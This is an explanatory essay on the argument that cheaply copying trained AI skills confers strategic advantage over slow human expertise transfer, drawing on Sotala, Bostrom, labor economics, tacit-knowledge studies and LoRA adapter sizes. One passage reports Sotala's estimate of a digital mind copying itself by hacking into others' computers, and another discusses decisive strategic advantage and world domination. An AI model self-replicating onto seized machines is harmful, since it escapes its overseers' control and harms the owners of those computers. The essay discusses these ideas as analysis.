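# Copying Trained AI Skills and the Slow Transfer of Human Expertise

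## The argument from copying and the terms it uses

A hospital that needs a second heart specialist has to wait years for somebody to finish training, or hire one away from another hospital, which then has a vacancy. A firm can start a second instance of an AI model with all the trained skill of the first, and then as many more as its computers can run. Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued from this difference that AI systems, or the people who run them, will gain economic power that human organizations cannot match, and perhaps political power too.

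A model's skill sits mostly in its weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine how it responds. Weights are stored as ordinary computer files, and many instances can run from the same weights at once. An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. Developers start with a general model, called a base model, and turn it into a specialist, a model that is expert in one kind of work. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the base model further on a narrower task such as reading heart scans. They can also use an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or a skill document (written instructions that the model reads before a task).

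Much human expertise is tacit knowledge, know-how that its holder cannot fully put into words. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to get worse may be unable to say what she noticed, so a trainee has to learn the skill by working beside her rather than from a manual. A model's weights may hold know-how that is just as hard to put into words, but they are stored in a file that people can copy without understanding it.

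Copying a model's weights duplicates what it learned in training, but not what one instance has since learned on the job. That information is in the session's records and working memory, which a firm can copy separately.

### Where the claim comes from

Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists ways in which a mind running on a computer might outperform a human one. It covers two hypothetical kinds of mind: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which need not resemble a human mind internally, and uploads, which are human minds moved into software. Two of the advantages that Sotala classes as cooperative involve copying.

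"Copyability" means the duplication of a whole mind. A human needs nine months of gestation and then nearly two or even three decades to become productive. Raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to figures Sotala cites, while copying a digital mind costs nothing beyond access to the hardware. "Transfer of skills" means copying only particular skills. If a mind's skills can be separated into self-contained modules, a mind that has mastered one skill can pass that module to other minds without otherwise changing them.

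The child-rearing comparison slightly overstates the machine's advantage. Hospitals don't pay to raise their cardiologists from birth, and the comparison omits the cost of building the first digital mind, so it is fair only for the second and later copies. Sotala's distinction between copyability and the transfer of skills has held up better. Starting another instance from the same weights is copyability in his sense, and giving a model an adapter or a skill document is close to his transfer of skills.

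Sotala also estimated how many copies one mind could make of itself by hacking into other people's computers. He assumed that it could seize no more machines than the largest criminal networks of the time, that personal computers would become a hundred times as powerful, and that the mind needed 10^13 calculations a second to run, which gives about 12,000 copies. The result depends mostly on the last assumption. For an upload, Sotala cites estimates of 10^18 to 10^25 calculations a second, and at those rates the same stolen network could not run one upload.

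The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a longer list, of ten advantages, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is excerpted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The five hardware advantages are the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and reliability and lifespan. The five software advantages are editability, duplicability, goal coordination, memory sharing, and new modules and algorithms.

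Bostrom's "duplicability" means that one can quickly make enough faithful copies of a program to fill the available hardware. It is the same idea as Sotala's copyability, but it states the hardware limit. A human child, by contrast, starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. Under "memory sharing," Bostrom adds that biological brains need extended training and mentorship, whereas digital minds can swap data files. A billion copies of a program could synchronize their databases periodically, so that anything one copy had learned in the previous hour would be available to all of them.

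Memory sharing is much more ambitious than duplicability. A duplicate only has to match the original when it is made. For memory to be shared, whatever thousands of instances later learn in different places must be able to go into a common store in a form the others can use.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) return to copying in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, a paper mostly about the moral claims such minds might have on us. They point out that when someone deletes a digital mind, a complete copy of the newest edition can immediately replace it. When human workers leave and are replaced (turnover), their employer has to pay for much of the same expertise again. The owner of a model keeps the file whether or not any instance is running.

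People who build these systems still make this claim. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report largely by Google DeepMind researchers, lists "lossless replication" of memory state as well as code among the advantages of digital intelligence. It describes how a society of AIs might simulate or replay many lifetimes of experience, fine-tune a specialist instance on them, run many copies of it to meet demand, and later halt the surplus without irreversible loss.

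Dwarkesh Patel, who runs an interview podcast, applies the idea to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He asks what Google would do with a million AI software engineers, each with the skill, judgment and tacit knowledge of Jeff Dean or Noam Shazeer, two of its most celebrated engineers. He also imagines copying whole teams. A group that has worked well together, like the early staff of SpaceX, could take on a thousand projects at once. Firms would copy whichever combination of people had done best, which human companies cannot do. Because the cost of training would be spread over thousands of copies, a firm could also afford to train each specialist far more deeply than it would train any one person.

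Patel is 25% confident that his essay roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work, and that estimate applies only once AI systems can do basically anything a person can do. The essay contains no measurements, but it is useful as the clearest picture of what unlimited copying would do inside a firm.

### Copying is a separate advantage from speed or cleverness

Discussions of powerful AI often conflate copying with thinking faster and thinking better. Bostrom distinguished them, and the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarize his division. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans can't manage in practice. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and one can improve it by organizing them better or by adding more of them, as copying does.

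A copied specialist may be no cleverer or faster than the human expert it matches. If a model reads heart scans exactly as well as a good cardiologist and takes just as long on each, the argument from copying still applies in full, because a hospital with one such model can have five hundred. A much cleverer system would not give its owner this advantage if only one machine in the world could run it.

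Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. Shulman and Bostrom expect the cost of running a digital mind faster to rise roughly in proportion to its speed at first, so an owner who doubles the hardware can run either two minds at the original speed or one at twice that speed.

Which of the two is worth more depends on whether the work splits up. Sotala brings in Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, for this. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors finish the job faster than one processor by a factor of

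1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If instances take the place of processors and nine tenths of a job splits cleanly, ten instances finish about five times as fast as one. A thousand finish not quite ten times as fast, because the last tenth still has to be done step by step. This calculation also assumes that the instances lose no time sharing what they have done. Sotala also gives the standard reply that extra processors let people take on bigger problems even when they can't finish the old ones sooner. A great deal of expert work also consists of separate jobs. For example, scans from five hundred patients can be read independently, so five hundred instances get through five hundred times as much work as one.

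### The argument in five premises

Sotala, Bostrom and Patel each supply parts of the argument. Put together, it runs:

1. People pass on expertise slowly and at high cost.
2. The owner of a model can copy its skill exactly and cheaply.
3. The copy works as well in a new place as the original did in the old one.
4. Many copies produce much more than a few.
5. Rivals cannot do the same.

Therefore whoever holds the copied skill gains a strategic advantage.

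"Strategic advantage" can mean anything from a healthy lead in one market to control of everything. Bostrom's term for the extreme case is "decisive strategic advantage". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as a position of superiority sufficient to let an agent "achieve complete world domination". According to the entry, what counts as decisive depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more than the power to destroy, because the winner may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

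*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) makes one of the more modest arguments, that copying can lead to market power. The surgeon with the best reputation in town has limited hours, so the patients she turns away keep other surgeons in business. An AI agent with the best reputation can serve every client who asks, provided its owner can run enough instances. The paper therefore treats monopolization as a major concern once one agent's reputation is far enough ahead of its competitors'.

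A monopoly in one line of work falls far short of world domination. The philosopher John Danaher saw the same gap in Sotala's list in a 2013 commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute. He thought the advantages made a reasonably powerful case that AI could outdo humans, but were "not quite enough in themselves" for the larger conclusions people wanted to draw. Someone still had to show that they were advantages of the right kind. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue that each step in an argument about AI catastrophe needs its own support, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. Each step in the argument from copying also needs separate support, because people tend to quote its best-supported premise, that copying a model is cheap and exact, on its own.

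Even that premise had conditions from the start. Sotala says in his conclusions that copyability depends on having enough hardware to run many minds, and the available machines limit how many of Bostrom's copies can run. Copying a file costs almost nothing, but running the copy uses computing time for as long as it works. The cost model in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates training costs from running costs. If training costs *T* and the firm deploys the system *n* times, each deployment carries *T*/*n* of the training cost plus its own running cost. As *n* grows, the training share approaches zero, but the running cost of each deployment does not shrink. Patel's claim that the marginal copy "costs pennies" is therefore a guess about future computing prices.

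Sotala's other condition is that minds be easy to understand and modify. He attaches it to the transfer of skills and to several of his other advantages, but not to copyability. That seems right, because a firm can duplicate a whole specialist that nobody understands, but moving one skill from one model to another requires separating that skill cleanly from the rest of the model. Bostrom similarly warns that direct memory sharing needs standardized formats for representing what a mind knows, so it would not work between just any pair of machine intelligences, and he rules it out for the first generation of uploads. Two models from different companies may not have a common format, but instances that run from the same weights already do, so Genewein and colleagues expect such instances to be able to share even the raw learning signal from training.

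The premise about new places gets much less attention. Neither Sotala's survey nor Bostrom's ten advantages deals with what happens when a skill learned in one organization is used in another. Patel touches on this but doesn't treat it as a separate issue. He would train every copy to have, among other things, intimate knowledge of every system and codebase the company relies on. This is situated knowledge, which means knowledge of a particular workplace's people, systems, history and unwritten rules. It is just as useful at another desk in the same company, but in a different company much of it is useless or wrong, and somebody has to supply the local equivalent.

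Sotala was also cautious about whether many copies would produce much more than a few. Following the economist Robin Hanson, he expected copying to drive wages down until each copy was poor, while the copies as a group controlled great wealth. Whether they could use that wealth would depend on how well they cooperated, and he doubted that uploads would cooperate any better than people do. Bostrom avoids this problem by imagining a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal. Identical weights have not solved the problem for present systems, which still coordinate poorly according to *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026).

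The argument also depends on what the copies are compared with. Sotala reports James Bach's objection that corporations, churches and governments are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AGI would increase their power without changing its nature. On that view, a thousand copies should be compared with a thousand-person firm, not with one expert. Sotala answers that organizations can add people but get none of the cooperative advantages he lists, and that they lose efficiency as they grow. This answer depends on the assumption that copies do cooperate better.

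The premise about rivals is the weakest of the five as it stands, because easy copying counts against it. If one firm can make many copies of a specialist overnight, so can any competitor that has the weights or can train a comparable model. Some developers release their weights, and NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, calls powerful models with widely available weights "open foundation models". Patel argues that once labor is trivial to copy, it no longer gives any firm an advantage, and firms gain an edge only from what competitors still can't get. In his example, General Motors could clone engineers as good as Tesla's but would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the driving data behind it.

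A lead could still matter if it opened up faster than others could respond. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took this view in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. Without such changes, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. On his view, the premise about rivals depends on how long a firm has the copies to itself and whether it can turn them in that time into something its competitors can't copy.

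## What it costs people to pass on expertise

A student who entered an American medical school in the autumn of 2026 and wants to become a cardiologist will finish training in about 2036. The training follows a college degree and consists of four years of medical school, three of residency in internal medicine and three of a cardiology fellowship, and spending more money does little to shorten it.

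The argument from copying assumes that people pass on expertise slowly and at high cost. Medical training is clearly slow, but its cost is harder to measure, partly because residents treat patients while they learn and partly because students, taxpayers and hospitals share the cost. Economists have better figures for what employers spend when they hire or lose a skilled worker. These range from about one month's to nearly three years' pay, and much of the variation comes from what each study counts as a cost.

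### Bringing a new hire up to speed

Some of the most detailed figures come from surveys of Swiss firms. *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) found that filling a skilled job cost between 10 and 17 weeks of wages on average, depending on the size of the firm. *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018) put the Swiss average at about 16 weeks. The search for a candidate accounted for only 21% of that, or a little over three weeks' pay. Another 53%, about eight and a half weeks, came from the newcomer's low initial output and formal training. The remaining 26%, about four weeks, came from the disruption when colleagues taught the newcomer informally.

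These workers were already skilled when they arrived, so the figures leave out their earlier apprenticeships or degrees. The firms were paying for the last stage of training, in which skilled workers learn to do their job in a particular workplace.

German firms pay roughly half as much, even though the two countries are neighbors and economists measured much the same thing in both. Muehlemann, in *The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany*, found an average of a little over 8 weeks' wages, or 4,700 euros, for each skilled hire.

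In both countries, costs rise faster than the number of hires. Blatter and colleagues found that the cost of one more hire was as high as 24 weeks of wages. In Germany, Muehlemann found that a firm that hired 1% more people paid 1.3% more in total. If that ratio held over a wider range, a firm that doubled its hiring would pay about two and a half times as much. This may be because suitable candidates become harder to find and the people who can teach them have limited time.

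### The expert's time

A junior surgeon or lawyer needs much more teaching than four weeks of colleagues' time. They train for years beside a senior person, whose working day limits how many juniors can learn that way. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) treats the expert's time as a key bottleneck. An expert has to be present to pass on the knowledge and can be in only one place at a time.

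People seem to learn things beside an expert that they don't learn working alone. Ide cites a study by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) of software engineers at a Fortune 500 company. The study used office closures and later return-to-office orders to compare engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who didn't. Younger engineers who sat nearby received more feedback and later wrote better code. Other firms were also more likely to hire them away.

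Teaching reduced the experienced engineers' own output. In an earlier version of the study, *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023), they wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. Hiring budgets rarely show this loss, because the firm pays the senior engineer's salary either way and sees only that less gets done. If another firm then hires the junior, it benefits from teaching it didn't pay for.

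### Paying again when people leave

The median American employee had been with the same employer for 3.9 years in January 2024, down from 4.1 two years earlier and the lowest since 2002, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employee Tenure in 2024* (2024). The agency's later note, *Median tenure with current employer was 3.5 years in private sector* (2025), gives a median of 6.5 years for the federal government. Tenure measures how long people have been in their jobs so far, not how long they will stay in total. Still, an employer that trains someone well can't count on keeping them for long.

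The effect of losing a worker is hard to measure, because people often leave firms that are already in trouble, and the departure can then seem to have caused the trouble. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, avoided this problem by studying unexpected deaths. They used German social security records to find about 34,000 firms with fewer than 30 employees where a worker had died unexpectedly. They left out workers who had been in hospital or on long sick leave in the five years before their death. They compared these firms with similar ones where nobody had died that year.

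After a worker died, the remaining workers at the firm earned about 0.6% more in the following year and were more likely to stay. Their pay would not have changed if the firm could have hired an outsider to step straight into the job. Over five years, their combined extra pay came to about €4,241, or 13% of the average deceased worker's annual earnings. The raises went mainly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died. When a manager or a highly skilled specialist died, colleagues in other occupations earned less, which suggests that their work had depended on that person.

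Jäger and colleagues infer from these changes that replacing a worker costs a firm between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual salary. They observed the extra pay directly but estimated the replacement cost using a model of how firms set wages. The 65% figure allows for the possibility that some of the extra pay was for longer hours. Bertheau, in *Identifying Core Parameters of Labor Market Models*, found that after unexpected deaths of workers in Denmark, surviving colleagues did work longer hours, while the firm's employment and output fell for a time.

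Even 65% is far above the one month's pay that employer surveys typically find, a comparison that Jäger and colleagues make. Surveys cover recruiting and training, while the estimate from deaths also includes the skill lost with the worker and the raises the firm had to give to keep everyone else.

American case studies fall in between. Equitable Growth, a think tank that wants stronger labor standards, reviewed 31 of them in *Improving U.S. labor standards and the quality of jobs*. Replacing a worker cost an average of 40% of annual pay, but the median was 23.5%, so a few expensive cases pull up the average.

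Turnover can also be cheap. In *How Costly Is Turnover?*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) tracked daily sales in small retail teams whose members had to give notice before leaving. They counted the effects of short-staffing, training replacements, the time remaining workers spent on recruiting, and the drop in morale once a departure became known. In total, 10% higher turnover cost about as much as a 0.6% wage increase. They attributed this low cost to the employer's personnel policies, so a well-run firm may avoid much of the cost of turnover. A replacement may also suit the job better than the person who left, but *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* (Zubanov and Shakina, 2023) found that the disruption outweighed this benefit in both of the retail firms it studied.

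If people hold a job for four years and replacing them costs 16 weeks' pay, as in Switzerland, the employer spends roughly 8% of its wage bill on replacement. The estimate from German deaths puts the share at roughly 16% at the low end and about 70% at the high end. The lower figures are an ordinary business expense, and only the highest would make turnover severely damaging to the employer.

Replacing an expert probably costs more than replacing an average worker. Jäger and colleagues found larger effects where the local labor market had few people in the dead worker's occupation, and the average worker in their sample earned only about €27,000 a year. The market for heart specialists in a small town that has only one is much thinner than the market for clerks around a typical German firm. However, no study here directly measures the cost of replacing a surgeon or a senior engineer.

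### Why the transfer is slow

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained in *Personal Knowledge* why expertise passes slowly between people. In a passage that Ide quotes, he wrote that "an art which cannot be specified in detail cannot be transmitted by prescription." An apprentice has to watch and imitate the master, and in doing so picks up rules that the master doesn't know he is following.

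In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser, after a Canadian defense laboratory had shown that it worked. Although published descriptions were available, he found no one who had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already had one. Contact with a go-between who had read the literature but never built a laser was not enough.

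Building the laser was hard partly because nobody knew which details mattered. In his later book *Changing Order* (1985), Collins describes how one builder had to keep the electrical leads short for the laser to work. A physicist who copied the circuit diagram correctly could still use leads that were too long, because the diagram showed how the parts were connected but not how far apart they should be. A visitor to a laboratory with a working laser could copy the layout without understanding the reason for it.

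Collins studied a few laboratories when the TEA laser was still new. Once manufacturers began to sell TEA lasers, a physicist could buy one without learning to build it. His result therefore applies best to expertise that nobody has yet put into a product or a standard procedure, which includes much, but not all, of what senior experts do.

Passing on expertise can be hard even inside a single company, where people have the same employer and no secrets to protect. In *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (1996), Gabriel Szulanski studied 122 attempts to move a successful practice from one part of a company to another, using 271 questionnaires from people involved at eight companies. He found that three problems mattered more than a department's unwillingness to share a practice or use one from elsewhere, which managers tend to blame for failures. The receiving department often lacked the background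 to use the practice, the two departments had a strained relationship, or nobody fully understood why the practice worked.

Szulanski calls the last of these causal ambiguity. It is the same problem as the laser leads, but at the scale of a company, and better incentives wouldn't have solved it. His evidence comes from questionnaires, though, so it depends on what participants remembered and were willing to report, and people may be reluctant to admit that they didn't want to cooperate.

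### What organizations forget

A firm can lose expertise even while its products and blueprints stay the same. The economist Lanier Benkard studied this in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), using production records for the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Aircraft makers usually need fewer hours of labor per plane as they build more. Lockheed's hours per plane fell at first, but rose after the company cut production in the 1970s.

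A standard learning curve can't explain that rise, because it assumes that experience only accumulates. Benkard's model lets experience decay, and his estimates imply that Lockheed lost almost 40% of its accumulated experience in a year, which it had to make up by building more planes. Layoffs and the movement of workers between jobs are the most likely reasons. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to the next. The estimate comes from one company and one plane, with unusually sharp swings in production, so the exact rate probably doesn't apply to a hospital or a bank.

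For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and studied how the bomb spread from one country to another. Countries new to the technology had to work out a great deal for themselves, even when they had detailed information about an earlier design, as the Soviet Union did from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The designers said their work depended on judgment that took years to acquire beside older colleagues.

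MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design work stopped and the last designers retired without successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. A later government would still have the documents and the physics, and unlike the first designers it would know that a bomb was possible, but it would have to reinvent much of the craft. The argument is partly speculative, since no nuclear power has tested it by letting its designers retire without replacing them.

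The expertise of the aircraft workers and weapons designers lasted only as long as people kept using or teaching it, while a stored model keeps its skills even if nobody uses it or teaches them to anyone.

### Where people replicate skill well

People copy some skills quickly and reliably. A million students can learn the same anatomy from one textbook, and printing another copy costs little. The part that the textbook leaves out is still slow to pass on, so an estimate of how hard it is to pass on human expertise should not count all medical knowledge as tacit.

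Companies can also reduce how much people have to understand. Intel did this with its "Copy Exactly!" method, which Intel's Chris McDonald described in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* (1998). Engineers develop a chip-making process in one factory, and later factories copy everything that might affect the result, down to fine details of the equipment. Previously, engineers at each new factory made changes they thought were improvements, and the factory then took a long time to get its output up to standard. Under the new method, engineers need a very strong reason to change anything.

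Copying every detail is a safe, practical response to causal ambiguity, where nobody knows which details matter. Copying a model's weights without understanding them is similar, but Intel has to build and equip a new factory each time, and its engineers still have to learn to run it.

Szulanski and Robert Jensen's *Presumptive Adaptation and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer* (2006) followed the Israeli franchise of Mail Boxes Etc., an American chain of postal and business-service shops. The franchise barely grew when the franchisee changed the model in advance to suit what it took to be local conditions. It grew quickly once it kept closely to the original. The study covers only one franchise in one country, but it is evidence against the common belief that a practice always needs adjusting before it will work somewhere new.

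In both cases, the company had standardized the work before it started copying it. A franchise manual can tell a new shop owner how to lay out the counter and what to charge. A manual is less useful to a senior partner in a law firm who has to tell a client to settle. The claim that human expertise takes a lot of time and effort to pass on is therefore strong for work that depends heavily on judgment, and much weaker for work that already follows a procedure.

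### Who pays for the training

The economist Gary Becker's *Investment in Human Capital* (1962) divides training into two kinds. General training makes a worker more productive at many employers, as when a doctor learns to read a heart scan. Firm-specific training is useful at only one. A doctor who learns her hospital's record system, and which surgeons she can reach on a Sunday, can use little of that knowledge at another hospital.

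In a competitive labor market, who pays for training depends on whether it is general or firm-specific. Once a worker has general training, any employer will pay her what she is now worth. A firm that financed the training would have to match that wage or lose her, and couldn't recover the cost either way. So Becker expected workers to pay for general training themselves, through fees or low wages while they learn. Firm-specific training doesn't raise other employers' offers, so the firm can recover some of the cost, and firm and worker tend to share it.

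Real firms pay for more general training than this simple case predicts. German apprentices learn an occupation partly at a firm and partly at a vocational school, and they can take their skills to other employers. Becker assumed firms could easily hire trained people from one another, but often they can't. *Hiring Costs of Skilled Workers and the Supply of Firm-Provided Training* reports that Swiss firms facing higher costs for outside hires train more people themselves. A one-standard-deviation rise in hiring costs goes with a 0.7-standard-deviation rise in training places.

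Becker's division also affects what an employer can save by using a copied model. A hospital never paid for most of a cardiologist's ten years of training, or paid only indirectly, through the high salary that scarce skill commands. It does pay to teach each new arrival the firm-specific part, which a model from outside will also lack.

Tacit skill is also hard to pay for, because nobody can check exactly what an expert has taught a junior, and no bank can repossess the skill if the junior fails to repay a loan. Ide argues that young people without money therefore work in exchange for their training. Junior investment bankers regularly work 100 to 110 hours a week, so their hourly pay is much lower than it looks, and medical residents are in a similar position. They do the routine tasks, and in return they get to watch what a senior person does with the results.

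### When a machine takes over the junior's work

If a machine does the routine tasks better than a junior, the junior has less to offer in exchange for training. Ide models the consequences for the next generation of experts.

Everyone in the model is a novice for one period and an expert in the next. An expert's project consists of *N* routine tasks, of which machines can do *I*. Each working expert therefore takes on *N* − *I* novices, and each novice becomes as skilled as the expert they worked for. Because the best experts train more than one successor and the weakest train none, skill rises from one generation to the next. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (*N* − *I*)^θ per period, where θ is larger when exceptional experts are more common.

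Now suppose that machines learn to do Δ more of the tasks. Write *s* for the share of each expert's novice places that disappears, which is Δ/(*N* − *I*). After *t* periods, output compared with an economy that never got the new machines is

(*m*/*h*)^Δ × (1 − *s*)^(θ − 1) × (1 − *s*)^(θ*t*),

where *m* is the productivity of a machine at a task and *h* that of a novice. The factor with *m*/*h* is the gain from having machines do the tasks better. (1 − *s*)^(θ − 1) is also a gain: as top experts take fewer novices, experts who previously couldn't get any are able to start work. (1 − *s*)^(θ*t*) is the loss, and it grows with every period, because the novices who moved have learned from weaker experts and go on to be weaker teachers themselves.

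Ide illustrates this with an example in which machines are twice as productive as novices, θ is 0.5, and the number of novices per expert falls from 1.7 to 1.2. With these values, the formula gives an immediate 68% jump in output. Output then falls by 16% per period relative to an economy without the new machines, and by the third period it is slightly below that economy's output. Every novice still has a job. The loss comes entirely from a change in whom novices learn from, so a government that tracked only the number of entry-level jobs would miss it.

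Those numbers are illustrative. In the July 2025 version of the paper, which used a slightly different model, Ide made a rough estimate for the United States. He assumed that annual growth is 2%, that about two thirds of it comes from passing on tacit knowledge, and that people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts. Under these assumptions, automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35. In the 30% case, output would be 7% to 12% higher within a decade but 16% to 20% lower after a century.

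As Ide acknowledges, these estimates leave out any new junior roles and any boost that AI gives to innovation. A modest boost could cancel a loss of 0.35 points. The model also keeps human experts in charge of every project throughout, which is a lot to assume over a hundred years. If AI systems took over that role too, a shortage of human successors would matter much less for output, though it might still matter to people who wanted someone able to check the work.

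In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) worry about a "Missing Junior Loop", in which firms automate entry-level work and so reduce the future supply of people who could verify what AI systems produce. Senior experts add to the problem when they turn their experience into training data for the systems that will replace them. But Catalini and colleagues also say that AI could give learners simulated practice and shorten the time they need to master a skill. If it does so on a large scale, the premise that people learn slowly will become less true.

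In a later version of his paper, Ide shows that automation can even speed up the transfer of knowledge. An expert who spends less time supervising each project may run more projects and take on more novices in total. This happens only if machines are much better than novices and the tasks still done by people don't use up the time saved. Some routine tasks teach novices nothing, so automating them doesn't harm training.

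Early evidence suggests there are fewer junior jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI. Ide cites Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), who found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged. He also cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found a 16% relative fall in employment for early-career workers in highly exposed occupations in 2025. In their August 2026 update, the gap was 19%. Results elsewhere are more mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found little measurable effect on earnings in Denmark despite widespread use of chatbots. Ide's prediction depends on whom the displaced juniors ended up learning from, which none of these studies tracked.

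## How a trained model's skill is copied, and when the copy stops fitting

Copying a model copies only the skills it already has, so the model must first learn the expert's skill. Polanyi's apprentice learned by watching a master at work. A model can learn in a roughly similar way from records of skilled people's work, such as their chats with customers or their readings of heart scans, so the experts don't have to explain how they do it.

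### Learning from people at work

Some of the earliest evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents while their employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that made suggestions during live chats. About 1,300 of the agents had access to it, according to NBER's *The Economics of Generative AI*. Access raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the best agents became slightly faster but their work got slightly worse.

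If the model had learned the best agents' habits and was passing them on, novices would gain most, because the best agents already had those habits. An earlier version of *Generative AI at Work* called the evidence for this transfer "suggestive", which seems fair, since an assistant that only looked up correct answers would also help novices most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found signs that agents learned from the assistant. If so, some skill passed from experts to a model and then to other people, without the experts spending time teaching.

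Later evidence from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba is more mixed. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send, edit or ignore the draft, and they used it in about a fifth of their chats. Access to the assistant cut the time they needed to identify a problem by 8.2%, or about three seconds, and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It did not measurably change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days, which is a better test of whether the agent had solved it.

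The weaker agents again gained most. Among the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers contacted support again. Ni and colleagues think the assistant interrupted these agents' routines. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and when top performers used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly. Blind trust in the AI is a less likely explanation, because these agents used its suggestions less than others did.

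In both studies a person decided what to send, so neither tested whether the model could do the expert's job alone. Ni and colleagues describe the training data as service chats, order details and customer information, and don't say that it came from the best agents in particular. The two studies support only the claim that a model can learn enough from workers' records to bring a novice's performance closer to a good agent's. The model may still lack much of what the best agent knows, and every copy of it will have the same gaps.

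### Copying the whole model

The owner of a trained model can copy its skill by copying all of the weights, an adapter, or a skill document. Copying all of the weights is the simplest. The leading language models have more than a trillion weights, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a set of experiments by the American AI company Thinking Machines. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link, which is fast but ordinary in a large data center, can move them in about 160 seconds.

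The copied file is identical to the original, bit for bit, and a computer can check this automatically. No human apprentice matches a master that closely. The receiving site still needs enough processors to hold two terabytes of weights in fast memory.

Only someone who has the file containing a model's weights can copy the model. Most businesses rent access to a leading model from its developer. They can pay to run more instances, but they can't take the weights elsewhere. How long the developer keeps its lead depends partly on how well these businesses could imitate the model and whether someone could steal it.

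Copying everything is also wasteful when the specialists differ only slightly. A company with a hundred specialists made from the same trillion-weight base model would have to store 200 terabytes, nearly all of it duplicate data.

### Copying only the difference

An adapter avoids this waste by storing only what the specialist has learned beyond the base model. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It changes each weight matrix, a grid of numbers that turns the input of one part of the model into its output, according to the formula

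W′ = W + γBA.

Here W is the original matrix from the base model and W′ is the specialist's version. A and B are much smaller matrices that make up the adapter, and γ is a constant that scales the adapter's effect. Only A and B change during training. B starts as all zeros, so the specialist is identical to the base model when training begins.

The adapter is small because A and B are thin. If W has *m* rows and *n* columns, then B has *m* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *n* columns, where *r* is called the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter for it contains 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192. Each unit of rank lets the adapter respond to one pattern in the input by adding one pattern to the output, so a higher rank allows more complicated changes.

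Thinking Machines counted the numbers in adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about eight billion weights. At two bytes a number, the sizes and transfer times are:

| File | Numbers | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion model | 3 million | 6 MB | 0.05 seconds at 1 Gbit/s |
| Rank-256 adapter for the same model | 0.70 billion | 1.4 GB | 11 seconds at 1 Gbit/s |
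| The whole 8-billion model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 128 seconds at 1 Gbit/s |
| A trillion-weight model | 1 trillion | 2 TB | 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s |

The smallest adapter file is about the size of two phone photos. If it holds a useful skill, copying the file is a negligible part of the work of passing that skill on.

### How much skill fits in an adapter

Thinking Machines tested whether small adapters learn less than full fine-tuning by training Llama and Qwen models both ways, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. When they trained the models to imitate example answers from small to medium instruction-following and reasoning datasets, LoRA adapters with enough rank learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and ended up performing just as well.

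Learning slowed when there was more data than the adapter had room for, and this happened sooner at low ranks. LoRA also did worse when it covered only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, and in some cases when training used very large batches of examples. Most of these results measure how well the model predicted the example text, so they don't directly show how well it would do a job.

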